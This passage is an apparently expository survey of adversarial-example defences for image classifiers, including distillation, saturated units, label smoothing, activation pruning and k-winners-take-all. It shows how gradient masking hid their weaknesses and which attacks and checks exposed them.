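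3. Train a second network with the same architecture on the soft labels, again at T = 100.
4. Deploy the second network with the temperature set back to 1.

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues gave two reasons to expect defensive distillation to help. First, soft labels carry extra information, which should stop the second network from becoming overconfident. For example, the label for a badly written 7 might give 60% to 7 and 40% to 1. Second, they differentiated the softmax and showed that, for fixed logits, raising the temperature T shrinks every derivative of the probabilities with respect to the pixels. Setting T back to 1 undoes the division of the logits by T, but they expected the lower sensitivity to persist in the weights and left a formal analysis of this step to future work.

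But the network learns larger logits during training, which cancel the division by T. To give the correct class a probability of 88% at T = 100, the network in the two-class example needs a gap of 200 between its logits instead of 2. At deployment, the softmax receives the full gap of 200, and the other class gets a probability of about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷. Standard 32-bit arithmetic can't represent a number that small, so the computer stores zero.

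Gradients that pass through the softmax vanish for the same reason. The gradient of the correct class's probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the logit gap. The gradient of the usual training loss, the cross-entropy −log p, also contains the factor 1 − p. Both gradients are exactly zero once p rounds to 1, however steep the logit gap is. But as in the earlier tenfold example, the rescaling doesn't move the decision boundary.

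Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues tested the defence with an attack that uses gradients to pick a few pixels and then changes them by a large amount. They tried to turn each of 100 test images into each of the nine other classes, changing at most 112 input features, or about 14% of an MNIST digit. These are the attack's success rates in per cent:

| Training temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
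| No distillation | 95.89 | 87.89 |
| 1 | 91.00 | 92.78 |
| 5 | 24.67 | 67.00 |
| 20 | 1.34 | 18.23 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 5.11 |

Accuracy on clean images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. The researchers also measured the gradients on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. With distillation at T = 100, the average gradient size was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 images, compared with 8 without distillation. They took this as evidence of lower sensitivity, but they computed in 32-bit arithmetic, which loses precision below about 10⁻³⁸, so gradients this small could equally result from a numerical failure.

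### Attacking the logits

In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) confirmed that the logits had grown. The sum of their absolute values averaged 5.8 on an ordinary MNIST network and 482 on one distilled at T = 100. The original experiments had attacked the softmax output, where the gradient vanished.

An older version of the same attack uses the logits directly and fails for a different reason. It gives changes in all logits equal weight, so it rejects a pixel that raises the target class's logit by 10 if that pixel also raises another class's logit by 15, even when that other logit is too low for the increase to affect the prediction. Distillation enlarges all the logits and makes this flaw much worse.

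Carlini and Wagner restored the gradient by dividing the logits by T before the softmax, and slightly changed the rule for choosing pixels. The attack then reached its target class on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 36.4 pixels on average. On an ordinary network it succeeded 86% of the time and changed an average of 45 pixels. These results show no sign that distillation protects a network. They also don't show that distillation makes a network easier to fool, because Carlini and Wagner had adapted the attack to distilled networks.

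Their next attack avoided the softmax altogether. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) searched for a small change δ that makes the network predict a chosen class t, by minimising

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ − zₜ, 0),

where the z's are the logits of the altered image and c sets the balance between a small change and a successful one. The second term falls to zero once no other class has a higher logit than t. Until then, its gradient depends only on the logits, so a saturated softmax can't erase it.

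This attack and its l0 and l-infinity versions succeeded on every image tested, for both ordinary and distilled networks. The table gives the average size of the change when the target class was chosen at random, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Data set and norm | Ordinary network | Distilled at T = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 |
| MNIST, l2 | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, l-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 |
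| CIFAR-10, l0 (pixels) | 13 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation adds almost no value, which fairly describes the MNIST results. On CIFAR-10, fooling the distilled network took nearly twice as large a change in the l2 and l-infinity norms as fooling the undistilled one, so distillation may have a small real effect. But the l-infinity change was still only 0.023, or about 6/255, which is within the usual budget of 8/255.

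*On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that distillation also protects against FGSM. Carlini and Wagner found that FGSM still did badly after they divided the logits by T, and could not explain why. Their own l-infinity attack succeeded on every image, so FGSM's poor performance reflects a weakness of FGSM rather than a strength of the defence. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledged that newer attacks evade the original method and proposed a variant.

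### Networks with saturated units

Distillation saturates only the softmax. In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) also saturated the units inside the network. They started from Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples, in which a network adds up many small changes to its inputs. A biological neuron can add up only about 10 to 100 inputs linearly because of electrical activity in its branches, and many of these branches behave like switches that are either firmly on or off.

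Nayebi and Ganguli did not copy this machinery. They added a penalty to the training loss that pushes every unit towards a flat part of its activation function:

λ Σ φ(h), summed over all units in all layers,

where h is the input to a unit, φ(h) is small when the unit is in or near a flat region, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged, so its penalty is max(0, h). A sigmoid unit squashes its input to a value between 0 and 1 and is flat at both ends. For this unit the penalty is the derivative of the sigmoid, σ(h)(1 − σ(h)), where σ is the sigmoid function. They raised λ gradually during training.

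On MNIST, under FGSM at ε = 0.25, a saturated sigmoid network kept 94.43% accuracy, compared with 0% for an ordinary sigmoid network and 81.71% for one with adversarial training. A saturated convolutional network reached 98.45%, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images.

Stronger attacks also often failed. Nayebi and Ganguli ran gradient descent for as many as 30 million iterations and could not turn some images into a chosen class, such as a 3 into a 7. L-BFGS, an optimiser that also estimates the curvature of the loss, failed in most cases within 1,000 iterations. These failures should have raised suspicion, because the attacks had no limit on the size of the perturbation. They could have replaced the 3 with an ordinary picture of a 7, which the network would normally classify as a 7.

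Nayebi and Ganguli attributed the robustness partly to the flatness of the network's output. As they moved in a straight line from an image of one class to an image of another, the output stayed nearly constant and then switched abruptly. They argued that an attack would have trouble crossing the flat stretches. Flat stretches would make the gradient hard to follow, but the image could still be close to the point where the output switches.

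Their other explanation is better supported. The saturated networks had a few very large weights and many close to zero. As in the 100-feature example, concentrating the weights can increase an input's l-infinity distance to a linear classifier's boundary. In a simple linear model, drawing random weights from those of a saturated network increased the perturbation needed, relative to the typical input size, by up to 300%.

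### A stable gradient for saturated networks

A network with a single sigmoid unit shows how an attacker can recover the gradient. Its output is σ(gx), where x is the input and the gain g controls how steep the sigmoid is. The network predicts class 1 when the output is above 0.5, which happens whenever x is above 0. The input x = 0.5 is therefore 0.5 from the decision boundary, whatever the gain.

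With a gain of 100, the output at x = 0.5 is σ(50), which differs from 1 by about 2 × 10⁻²² and rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. The computed derivative, 100 · σ(50)(1 − σ(50)), is therefore exactly zero, and FGSM does not change the input. With a gain of 1, the derivative is about 0.235, and its positive sign correctly indicates that lowering x lowers the output. Lowering x by 0.51 gives x = −0.01, where the original network, with its gain of 100, outputs σ(−1) = 0.27, so the prediction flips.

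*Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (Brendel and Bethge, 2017) applied this trick to full networks. Brendel and Bethge trained three-layer networks with the saturation penalty and reproduced the apparent robustness. For the sigmoid network, they lowered the gain, computed the FGSM perturbation from the resulting gradient, and tested the altered image on the original network. In the ReLU network, the softmax had saturated, so they scaled down the final layer's activations instead, much as Carlini and Wagner had divided the logits by T. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

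| Network | Clean images | Plain FGSM | FGSM with stable gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sigmoid | 98.0 | 2.5 | – |
| Saturated sigmoid | 97.2 | 96.6 | 1.7 |
| Ordinary ReLU | 98.7 | 0.2 | – |
| Saturated ReLU | 98.1 | 98.0 | 8.4 |

In the saturated sigmoid network, over 98% of the gradient entries were exactly zero, compared with none in the ordinary network. The rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than normal, which suggests they were rounding errors. For 97.9% of the images, every entry was zero, so plain FGSM did not change the image at all. On the remaining 2.1%, it succeeded 62% of the time.

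Brendel and Bethge also varied the gain at which they computed the gradient. FGSM was highly successful at less than a thousandth of the original gain, and became less successful as the gain rose and more of the gradient's entries became zero. They describe the necessary reduction as modest and say that it hardly alters the activations, which is hard to reconcile with a factor of a thousand. But the result doesn't depend on how closely the low-gain network resembles the original, because they measured FGSM's success on the original network.

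The experiment also weakens the explanation based on concentrated weights. Brendel and Bethge's saturated networks had weight distributions much like those Nayebi and Ganguli reported, yet the stable one-step attack still reduced the sigmoid network's accuracy to 1.7%.

Brendel and Bethge didn't have the original source code, so they could not rule out unintended differences in the implementation or the network parameters, or say for certain that their attack would work on the original networks. They also did not repeat the iterative attacks. They concluded that nobody had yet shown that the original robustness came from anything other than numerical limitations. It is reasonable to put the burden of proof on the claim of robustness, since the iterative attacks followed the gradient of the same saturated networks.

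### Capping activations

The bounded ReLU is a milder way to limit activations. It behaves like an ordinary ReLU up to a fixed cap and stays constant above it, so no unit can pass on an arbitrarily large value. *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* (2017) combined the bounded ReLU with training on images with added Gaussian noise. Generating noise takes far less computation than generating adversarial examples for training.

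Between zero and the cap, the slope of a bounded ReLU is still 1, so small changes pass through undamped. An attacker can therefore change many units a little without reaching the cap on any of them. Training on noise doesn't protect against this very well, since random noise rarely points in the direction that does the most damage.

*MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) reported that an existing, unmodified attack defeated the combined defence with 100% success. The adversarial examples needed only slightly more distortion than usual. Unlike the saturated networks, these networks did not obscure their gradients enough to stop a standard attack.

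### Label smoothing

Label smoothing damps a classifier's confidence by changing the labels it learns from. With ten classes, an ordinary label assigns 100% to the correct class, while a smoothed label might assign 90% to it and share the remaining 10% equally among the other nine. The loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the label, which happens when the correct class's logit exceeds each of the others by

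ln(0.90 / (0.10/9)) = ln 81 ≈ 4.4.

Label smoothing limits the margin because it gives the loss a minimum at a finite gap between the logits. With ordinary labels, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

*Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019) argued that label smoothing makes networks harder to fool. The paper shows that smoothing squeezes the logits together and narrows the difference between their input gradients. In a linear approximation, a smaller gradient difference means that the attacker needs a larger perturbation to overcome a given margin between logits, but squeezing the logits also reduces that margin. The paper qualifies its claim of greater robustness with "at least against gradient-based attack methods".

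*Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) analysed why label smoothing defeats most gradient-based attacks. Attacks that used larger steps, restarts and different starting points broke the smoothed networks. The paper concluded that smoothing gives neither real nor stable robustness.

Smoothing can also be part of adversarial training, with mixed results. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) cites earlier work by Pang and colleagues, who found that moderate smoothing improves robustness but too much can reduce it. To demonstrate the danger, the 2022 paper deliberately masked gradients by combining FGSM training with label smoothing and larger random starting perturbations, which made the networks appear more robust than they were. The paper attributes the masking to smoothing, but smoothing may not be the only cause, since Gomes's CIFAR-10 comparison showed that FGSM training can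 mask gradients without it.

### Zero gradients without a defence

Ordinary labels set no limit on the gap between the logits, so standard training can saturate a softmax unintentionally. Carlini and Wagner saw a mild form of this problem when they compared objectives for their attack on an undefended MNIST network. In one version of the attack, with random target classes, the objective based on logits succeeded every time, but the same formula with probabilities in place of logits succeeded only 44% of the time.

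Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found a much more severe case in networks that classify small images of bubbles on paper ballots as marked or unmarked. They trained six kinds of undefended classifier on four new data sets. One greyscale data set contained 42,679 images of clearly blank or clearly filled bubbles. Another added 423,703 artificial marks designed to be close to the border between marked and unmarked.

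They then ran PGD on 500 marked and 500 unmarked bubbles. The gradient at the first step was exactly zero on all 1,000 images for a ResNet-20 (a standard convolutional network) trained on the clear bubbles. A smaller convolutional network had a zero gradient on all 500 marked bubbles but on none of the unmarked ones. A linear support vector machine had no zero gradients.

Mahmood and colleagues traced the problem by working through the final layer by hand for two similar images of marks. For one image, the ResNet-20's logits were 49.2 and −48.6. The probability of the wrong class should have been about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, but the computer rounded it to zero and the probability of the correct class to 1. The cross-entropy gradient was then exactly zero, so after backpropagation the gradient at the pixels was zero too. For the other image, the logits were 18.5 and −18.1. The wrong class had a probability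 of about 10⁻¹⁶, which was large enough to produce a non-zero gradient.

The problem occurs in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and the lower-precision format that the software uses by default on recent graphics cards can make it worse. The researchers did not test 64-bit arithmetic. Starting the attack from a random point near the image does not reliably fix the problem, because zero gradients can reappear after the first step.

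As far as Mahmood and colleagues knew, nobody had previously seen gradient masking in classifiers without a defensive mechanism. Boenisch and colleagues had found signs of it in networks trained for privacy, but privacy training is a different kind of defence. The ballot networks are a clearer example of masking without a defence, because their zero gradients came only from ordinary training on an easy task.

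To restore the attack, Mahmood and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with a modified difference-of-logits-ratio loss. The original loss divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so it needs at least three classes. A ballot classifier has only two, so they dropped the division and kept the margin, which is the difference between the two logits. Its derivatives with respect to the logits are 1 and −1, however large the logits are, so its gradient doesn't vanish when the softmax saturates.

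They compared the two losses using APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The table gives the ResNet-20's robust accuracy (%) on clear bubbles at each l-infinity budget.

| Training data | Loss used by the attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear bubbles | Cross-entropy | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Clear bubbles | Margin | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 50.0 | 0 |
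| With borderline marks | Cross-entropy | 16.8 | 30.4 | 64.7 | 64.5 | 64.4 |
| With borderline marks | Margin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A budget of 255/255 lets the attacker replace a blank bubble with a filled one, so no accurate classifier can score 100% at that budget. But the cross-entropy attack never fooled the network trained on clear bubbles. When the training data included borderline marks, the network's accuracy under the same attack rose as the budget grew, which can't happen if the attack uses its budget well.

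Overestimating robustness in this setting could leave an election open to manipulation. Mahmood and colleagues calculated that an attack working on only 10% of blank bubbles could reverse a two-candidate race with a 2% margin, if 12% of voters left that race blank and every ballot carried the altered bubble.

The zero gradients only sometimes hid a weakness. The network trained on clear bubbles kept 100% accuracy at budgets up to 8/255, even when the attack used the margin loss instead of cross-entropy. The network trained with borderline marks, which a real tabulator also has to read, kept 30.4% accuracy at 8/255 under the cross-entropy attack but 0% under the margin-loss attack.

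## Pruning activations and keeping only the largest

A perturbation has to pass through a network's hidden units to reach the output, so switching many of those units off might stop some of it. Stochastic activation pruning chooses which units to keep partly at random, while a k-winners-take-all network keeps those with the largest activations for the given input. Both defences looked effective until other researchers changed how the attack computed its gradient.

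### Stochastic activation pruning

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, proposed a method (SAP) that works on an already trained network, without further training. In a layer with m activations h₁, …, hₘ, it has four steps:

1. Give activation j the sampling probability pⱼ = |hⱼ| / (|h₁| + … + |hₘ|).
2. Draw r times from this distribution, with replacement.
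3. Set every activation that never came up to zero.
4. Divide each survivor by its chance of surviving, 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ.

Suppose a layer has activations of 6, 3 and 1, and r = 3. The sampling probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the layer keeps the activations 94%, 66% and 27% of the time. When it keeps the smallest, step 4 raises that activation from 1 to about 3.7, so its average stays at 1. The classifier repeats the procedure in every layer and averages its output over several runs.

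The motive for SAP comes from game theory. The attacker chooses a perturbation to raise the loss, and the designer chooses a network to lower it. The best strategy in such a game is generally random, as in rock-paper-scissors, where any fixed choice loses to an opponent who knows it. This argument supports some kind of randomness, but it doesn't show that SAP's kind helps. Step 4 is a reason to doubt that it does because, as Dhillon and colleagues point out, pruning a linear model this way gives the same output on average as leaving it alone. Averaging over enough runs would therefore also leave the distance to the decision boundary unchanged.

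They tested SAP on a CIFAR-10 network with r equal to each layer's width. The attack moved each pixel by one brightness level per step and averaged the gradient over 10 random draws. The table gives accuracy in per cent at each l-infinity budget, including accuracy under an attack that computed its gradients on the original, unpruned network.

| Network under attack | Source of the gradients | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
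|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 89.8 | 66.3 | 50.1 | 31.0 |
| SAP | SAP | 83.3 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 76.7 |
| SAP | Original | 83.3 | 75.2 | 67.0 | 50.8 |

At a budget of 4/255, SAP appeared to raise accuracy from 31.0% to 76.7%. But an attacker who ignored the defence reduced accuracy to 50.8%, the same symptom of gradient masking that Papernot and colleagues had found on MNIST. Dhillon and colleagues explained that iterative attacks on SAP are noisier and need much more computation. Averaging over 1,000 draws took them about six hours for 512 images on eight graphics processors. Athalye and colleagues reject that sort of protection because slowing an attack doesn't make the classifier more robust. The attack also used only four steps at the largest budget.

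Dhillon and colleagues tried other kinds of randomness, including dropout (which removes each activation with the same probability) and random noise on the weights or activations. None matched SAP, and they did not establish why.

### Two attacks on SAP

Athalye and colleagues ran a longer attack that summed the gradient over 10 random draws at every step. They also fixed a numerical problem in which dividing by survival probabilities close to zero made the gradients explode. SAP's accuracy fell to 9% at ε = 0.015 and to 0% at ε = 0.031, or about 8/255. Even when they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the network ten times out of ten, accuracy was below 10% at the larger budget.

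However, these figures came from a faulty copy of the defence. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, explain that the copy didn't average the output over several runs. To recover the reported clean accuracy of about 83%, Carlini had set r to twice the width of each layer, so the network pruned less than it should have. With r corrected and the output averaged over 100 runs, the attack reached its target class on fewer than half of the images at ε = 0.031, even after more than 10,000 steps.

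Dhillon and Carlini then looked for gradient masking. Adversarial examples built on the unpruned network reached their target class 70% of the time on the pruned one, so the unpruned network's gradients were evidently useful. They then attacked SAP directly, running the image forward through the pruned network at each step but computing the gradient as if no units had been dropped. This reduced SAP's accuracy to 0.1% at ε = 0.031.

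The technique is an instance of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues had developed for layers with no useful derivative, such as rounding. BPDA keeps the forward computation unchanged but replaces the layer with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Dhillon and Carlini warn that BPDA uses an incorrect gradient and often makes attacks less effective. It probably works on SAP because step 4 keeps the pruned network close to the original on average.

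The erratum confirms the original verdict on SAP but not the reason given for it, because averaging over 10 draws wasn't enough to defeat the corrected version, which works as designed. The attack's failure could easily have been mistaken for evidence of robustness.

### Keeping the k largest activations

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, set out to break the gradient deliberately. They asked whether a network's adversarial examples could be "evasive rather than eliminated". Their activation function, k-WTA, replaces ReLU. It keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero:

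φₖ(y)ⱼ = yⱼ if yⱼ is among the k largest entries of y, and 0 otherwise.

The value of k is a fixed share γ of the layer's width, typically 10% or 20%. A convolutional network selects the k largest activations from all the channels and positions in a layer together.

The output jumps whenever one value replaces another among the k largest. For example, suppose a layer has values of 5, 3.01 and 3.00, followed by weights of 1, 2 and −2. With k = 2, only the first two values are kept, and the score is 5 + 6.02 = 11.02. If a tiny change to the image raises the third value to 3.02, it replaces the second, and the score drops to 5 − 6.04 = −1.04. ReLU would keep all three values, and the same change would only move the score from 5.02 to 4.98.

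The case for k-WTA as a defence is that these jumps are everywhere. Between jumps the network is a linear function, but Xiao and colleagues argue that even a tiny perturbation will almost always cross a jump, where the gradient is undefined. They prove a version of this for one layer with random weights. Let m be the number of inputs to the layer, and β the squared length of the change relative to that of the input, not counting any change that merely rescales the input. The set of winners then almost certainly changes if the layer's width is at least of the order of

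(m/(γβ)) · log(m/(γβ)).

Wider layers therefore react to smaller changes. According to the paper, training still works because jumps are much rarer as the weights change than as the input changes, and because the loss sums over many examples whose sets of winners barely overlap.

The theorem is about how often the winners change and doesn't establish how far an image is from one that the network misclassifies. Large jumps could even shorten that distance, as the drop from 11.02 to −1.04 suggests.

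Xiao and colleagues compared k-WTA with ReLU on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. The table gives accuracy in per cent with γ = 0.1. The last column is for adversarial examples built on a different kind of network.

| Training and activation | No attack | Strongest attack tried | Transferred examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ReLU | 92.9 | 0.0 | 18.9 |
| Ordinary, k-WTA | 89.3 | 13.1 | 62.6 |
| Adversarial, ReLU | 83.5 | 43.6 | 71.0 |
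| Adversarial, k-WTA | 78.9 | 50.7 | 73.4 |

Unlike SAP, k-WTA was weaker against direct attacks than against transferred ones, and Xiao and colleagues took this as a sign that masking was not making the network easier to attack from outside. They also knew of no smooth approximation of k-WTA that would make BPDA possible, and expected the errors of any such approximation to build up from layer to layer. But an attacker without the gradient can also query the defended network itself, and *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) points out that the original tests did not include such an attacker.

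### Estimating a slope across the jumps

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, first ran PGD for 400 steps, where the original evaluation had used 20 to 40. The loss fluctuated instead of rising steadily, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the margin along a random direction and found that it stayed roughly constant between jumps, all within a change of 0.1% to the input. The gradient therefore describes only the level stretch that the image is on.

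An attacker can get around this by measuring the slope over a longer distance. If the loss is shaped like a staircase with steps 0.01 wide and 0.01 high, its derivative is zero on every step, but the loss rises by 0.06 between x − 0.03 and x + 0.03, which gives a slope of 1.

An image has thousands of pixels, so the attack samples random directions. It draws perturbations δ from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, compares the loss L on either side of the image, and averages:

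g = (1/(σ²M)) Σ [L(x + δ) − L(x − δ)] δ, summed over M/2 random draws of δ.

Directions that raise the loss more get more weight in the average. If the loss were linear, g would on average equal its true gradient. Tramèr and colleagues set σ = 8/255, the same as the budget, and used M = 20,000 perturbed images for each of 100 steps, which is two million evaluations of the network for every image.

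(The formula printed in their paper averages gradients at the perturbed points, not differences in the loss. But the text describes a black-box attack based on finite differences, and *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) identifies it as NES, a method that needs only the network's outputs. The distinction matters because, as in Goodfellow's criticism of CLEVER, every gradient sampled on a staircase is zero.)

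Accuracy fell from 13.1% to 0% for the ordinarily trained k-WTA network and from 50.0% (their figure for the original claim) to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. In Xiao and colleagues' own tests, an adversarially trained network with ordinary ReLU units kept 43.6% accuracy, so adding k-WTA appears to have destroyed nearly all the robustness that adversarial training provides. This is probably because PGD couldn't find the k-WTA network's adversarial examples during training, so the network didn't learn to resist them.

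AutoAttack also exposed much of the weakness. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) used it on a k-WTA network and reduced robust accuracy from the reported 52.4% to 18.5%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 20.4% by itself. The two PGD variants reduced it only to 40.0% and 32.3%, and a third gradient-based attack fooled the network on no additional images.

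AutoAttack still overestimated the defence's robustness. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* measured the accuracy of an adversarially trained k-WTA network as 5.4% under AutoAttack and 2.3% under an attack that an automated search assembled from standard parts. The researchers left NES out of those parts to see whether the search could find an alternative.

### Fixed and input-dependent sparsity

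In both defences, a gradient applies to only one set of surviving units. SAP draws a new set on every run, and a k-WTA network switches to a new one after a tiny change to the image. This makes the attacker's gradient noisy or broken, but images that fool the network still exist within the allowed perturbation. The successful attacks either put the dropped units back or averaged over many sets of winners.

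Fixed sparsity removes the same parts of the network for every input. A designer chooses a mask of zeros and ones once, multiplies the weights by it and deploys the smaller network. An attacker can differentiate that network exactly, so this kind of pruning doesn't break the gradient the way SAP and k-WTA do. It also doesn't necessarily make the network harder to fool. When Dhillon and colleagues kept only the largest weights of their CIFAR-10 network, light pruning left it about as easy to fool as before, and heavy pruning quickly lowered its accuracy on clean images. They observed that perturbations still pass through the surviving weights.

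Pruning can work better when the mask is chosen for robustness. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) describes one such method, HYDRA, which gives each weight a score, adjusts the scores during adversarial training, keeps the highest-scoring weights and trains the pruned network adversarially again. A slight change in the scores can replace many of the selected weights. *S2AP* (2025) trains the scores so that small changes in them affect the loss less, and reports better robustness. But much of this robustness may come from the adversarial training.

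Results for fixed pruning are mixed. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) cites a 2019 study by Cosentino and colleagues in which networks with up to about 96% of their weights removed could outperform the original network under attack. *Two is Better than One* (2025) says that earlier adversarial pruning methods lost robustness at high sparsity and performed poorly against adaptive attacks.

*Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) removed the 80% of a network's weights that responded most to differences between image styles. The sparse network did better than the full one under FGSM and PGD attacks at nearly every strength on two data sets. The paper suggests that attacks may exploit the same weights, but notes that sensitivity to style differs from sensitivity to small perturbations. A fixed mask also makes proofs easier, as with the guarantee Steunou and colleagues calculated for their sparse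 projection.

Recent evidence on input-dependent sparsity is more limited. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) inserted sparse autoencoders into two language models, Gemma-2 9B and LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a small number of active features, which vary with the input. The attacks added an optimised string of text to a prompt. The fewer features the autoencoder kept active, the less often attacks transferred between the original model and the modified one. Inserting it in an early layer gave the most protection but could disturb the model's normal behaviour, while inserting it in a late layer did little.

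The paper's main evidence is this drop in transfer, and it concentrates on transferred attacks rather than attacks computed on the modified model itself. But attacks can transfer poorly to a model that has almost no robustness. For example, the ordinarily trained k-WTA network did far better than its ReLU counterpart on transferred examples, but its accuracy fell to 0% when an attacker estimated the slope on the network itself.

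## Tests that separate real robustness from hidden gradients

The attacks that defeated the saturated, pruned and k-WTA networks each depended on someone suspecting that particular defence. Athalye and colleagues also listed general warning signs, which are results that should not occur if an attack uses its budget well. Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, so trusting it requires checking the attack first.

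### Results that a working attack should not produce

PGD can reach any point that FGSM can reach, and it can change direction after each step. If FGSM fools a network more often than PGD does, PGD has probably got stuck at a local optimum.

PGD can also look weaker than FGSM simply because its steps are too small. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, attacked a small neural network that separates malicious network traffic from harmless traffic. They averaged its accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.30 standard deviations per feature. FGSM left an average accuracy of 71.3%, while PGD with ten steps of 0.01 left 76.1%, so PGD looked like the weaker attack. Steps of 0.02 lowered the average to 72.4%, and steps of 0.05 to 67.9%.

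PGD probably did worse than FGSM at the smaller step sizes because it couldn't make full use of the large budgets. Ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature by at most 0.10, and ten steps of 0.02 by at most 0.20, so neither can use all of a 0.30 budget. Ten steps of 0.05 can, and at that step size PGD overtakes FGSM. The paper instead attributes the problem to small budgets, where the steps overshoot the limit and the attack clips them back. PGD's weaker results were a valid warning of a problem with the attack, but the network's gradients were fine.

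A second sign of hidden gradients is a black-box attack that beats a white-box one. Papernot and colleagues had already seen this on MNIST. The paper that introduced thermometer encoding, a 2018 defence that turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros, reported 80% accuracy under a white-box attack but only 67% on examples transferred from another network.

The reverse result is weak evidence of robustness. Tramèr and colleagues point out that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually can't disprove a claimed accuracy below about 50%. Xiao and colleagues had used this comparison to argue that k-WTA was not harmfully masking its gradients.

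Some black-box attacks fail for the same reason as gradient attacks. ZOO estimates the gradient by changing one feature at a time and measuring how the loss changes. Rajhans and Khawarev tried it on XGBoost, a classifier that adds up the outputs of many decision trees. Its output is constant within small regions of the input space. A change to one feature usually stays inside one region, and the estimated slope is then zero. On data about phishing websites, XGBoost's average accuracy was 98.0% under ZOO and 36.2% under Square Attack. Raising the number of ZOO steps from 20 to 200 made no difference. The attack on k-WTA avoided this problem by measuring slopes over a distance as large as the whole budget.

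Attacks with an unlimited budget should also always succeed, but they did not always succeed on the saturated networks. A very large budget can be an equally useful test. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image the same grey. The classifier must then give every image the same label, so with ten equally common classes its accuracy can't exceed 10%.

A defence based on error-correcting codes had a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at that budget. Its developers cited the rapid drop in accuracy at larger budgets as evidence against gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues saw the same curve as evidence of masking, because accuracy didn't fall far enough. They found that the implementation took a logarithm after a sigmoid and then another inside the loss, which made the gradients numerically unstable. After they removed the unnecessary steps and attacked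 the logits, accuracy at a budget of 0.031 fell from the reported 57% to under 5%.

Similarly, accuracy under attack should never rise as the budget grows, or exceed accuracy on clean images, since the attacker can leave an image unchanged. The FGSM-trained network that Gomes tested failed both tests. It was more accurate under FGSM at 8/255 than on clean images, and at 16/255 its accuracy rose to 88.5%.

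Athalye and colleagues also recommend trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget. If any of these are adversarial where gradient attacks found nothing, the gradient attacks have failed. Tramèr and colleagues tested a defence built from generative models, and a few thousand random trials per image pushed its accuracy on MNIST below 50%. This revealed a real weakness other than gradient masking. The classifier was randomised and misclassified unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could succeed by submitting the same image repeatedly.

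### Networks that show only some of the signs

Gomes ran several of these checks on a range of CIFAR-10 networks. The table below shows their accuracy in per cent, at a budget of 8/255 unless the column gives another. SPSA is a black-box attack that estimates slopes from the network's outputs at random nearby points. Gradient clipping limits the size of the weight updates during training. Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter are published defences.

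| Network | No attack | FGSM | PGD | PGD, 16/255 | PGD, unlimited | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best published network under AutoAttack | 88.0 | 68.0 | 65.0 | 37.0 | 0.0 | 70.0 | 61.5 |
| FGSM training, ε = 16/255 | 71.0 | 77.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient clipping | 93.0 | 54.0 | 11.5 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 41.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 91.5 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 70.0 | 4.0 | 73.0 | 39.0 |
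| Feature Scatter | 87.0 | 71.5 | 67.5 | 61.5 | 0.0 | 67.0 | 39.0 |

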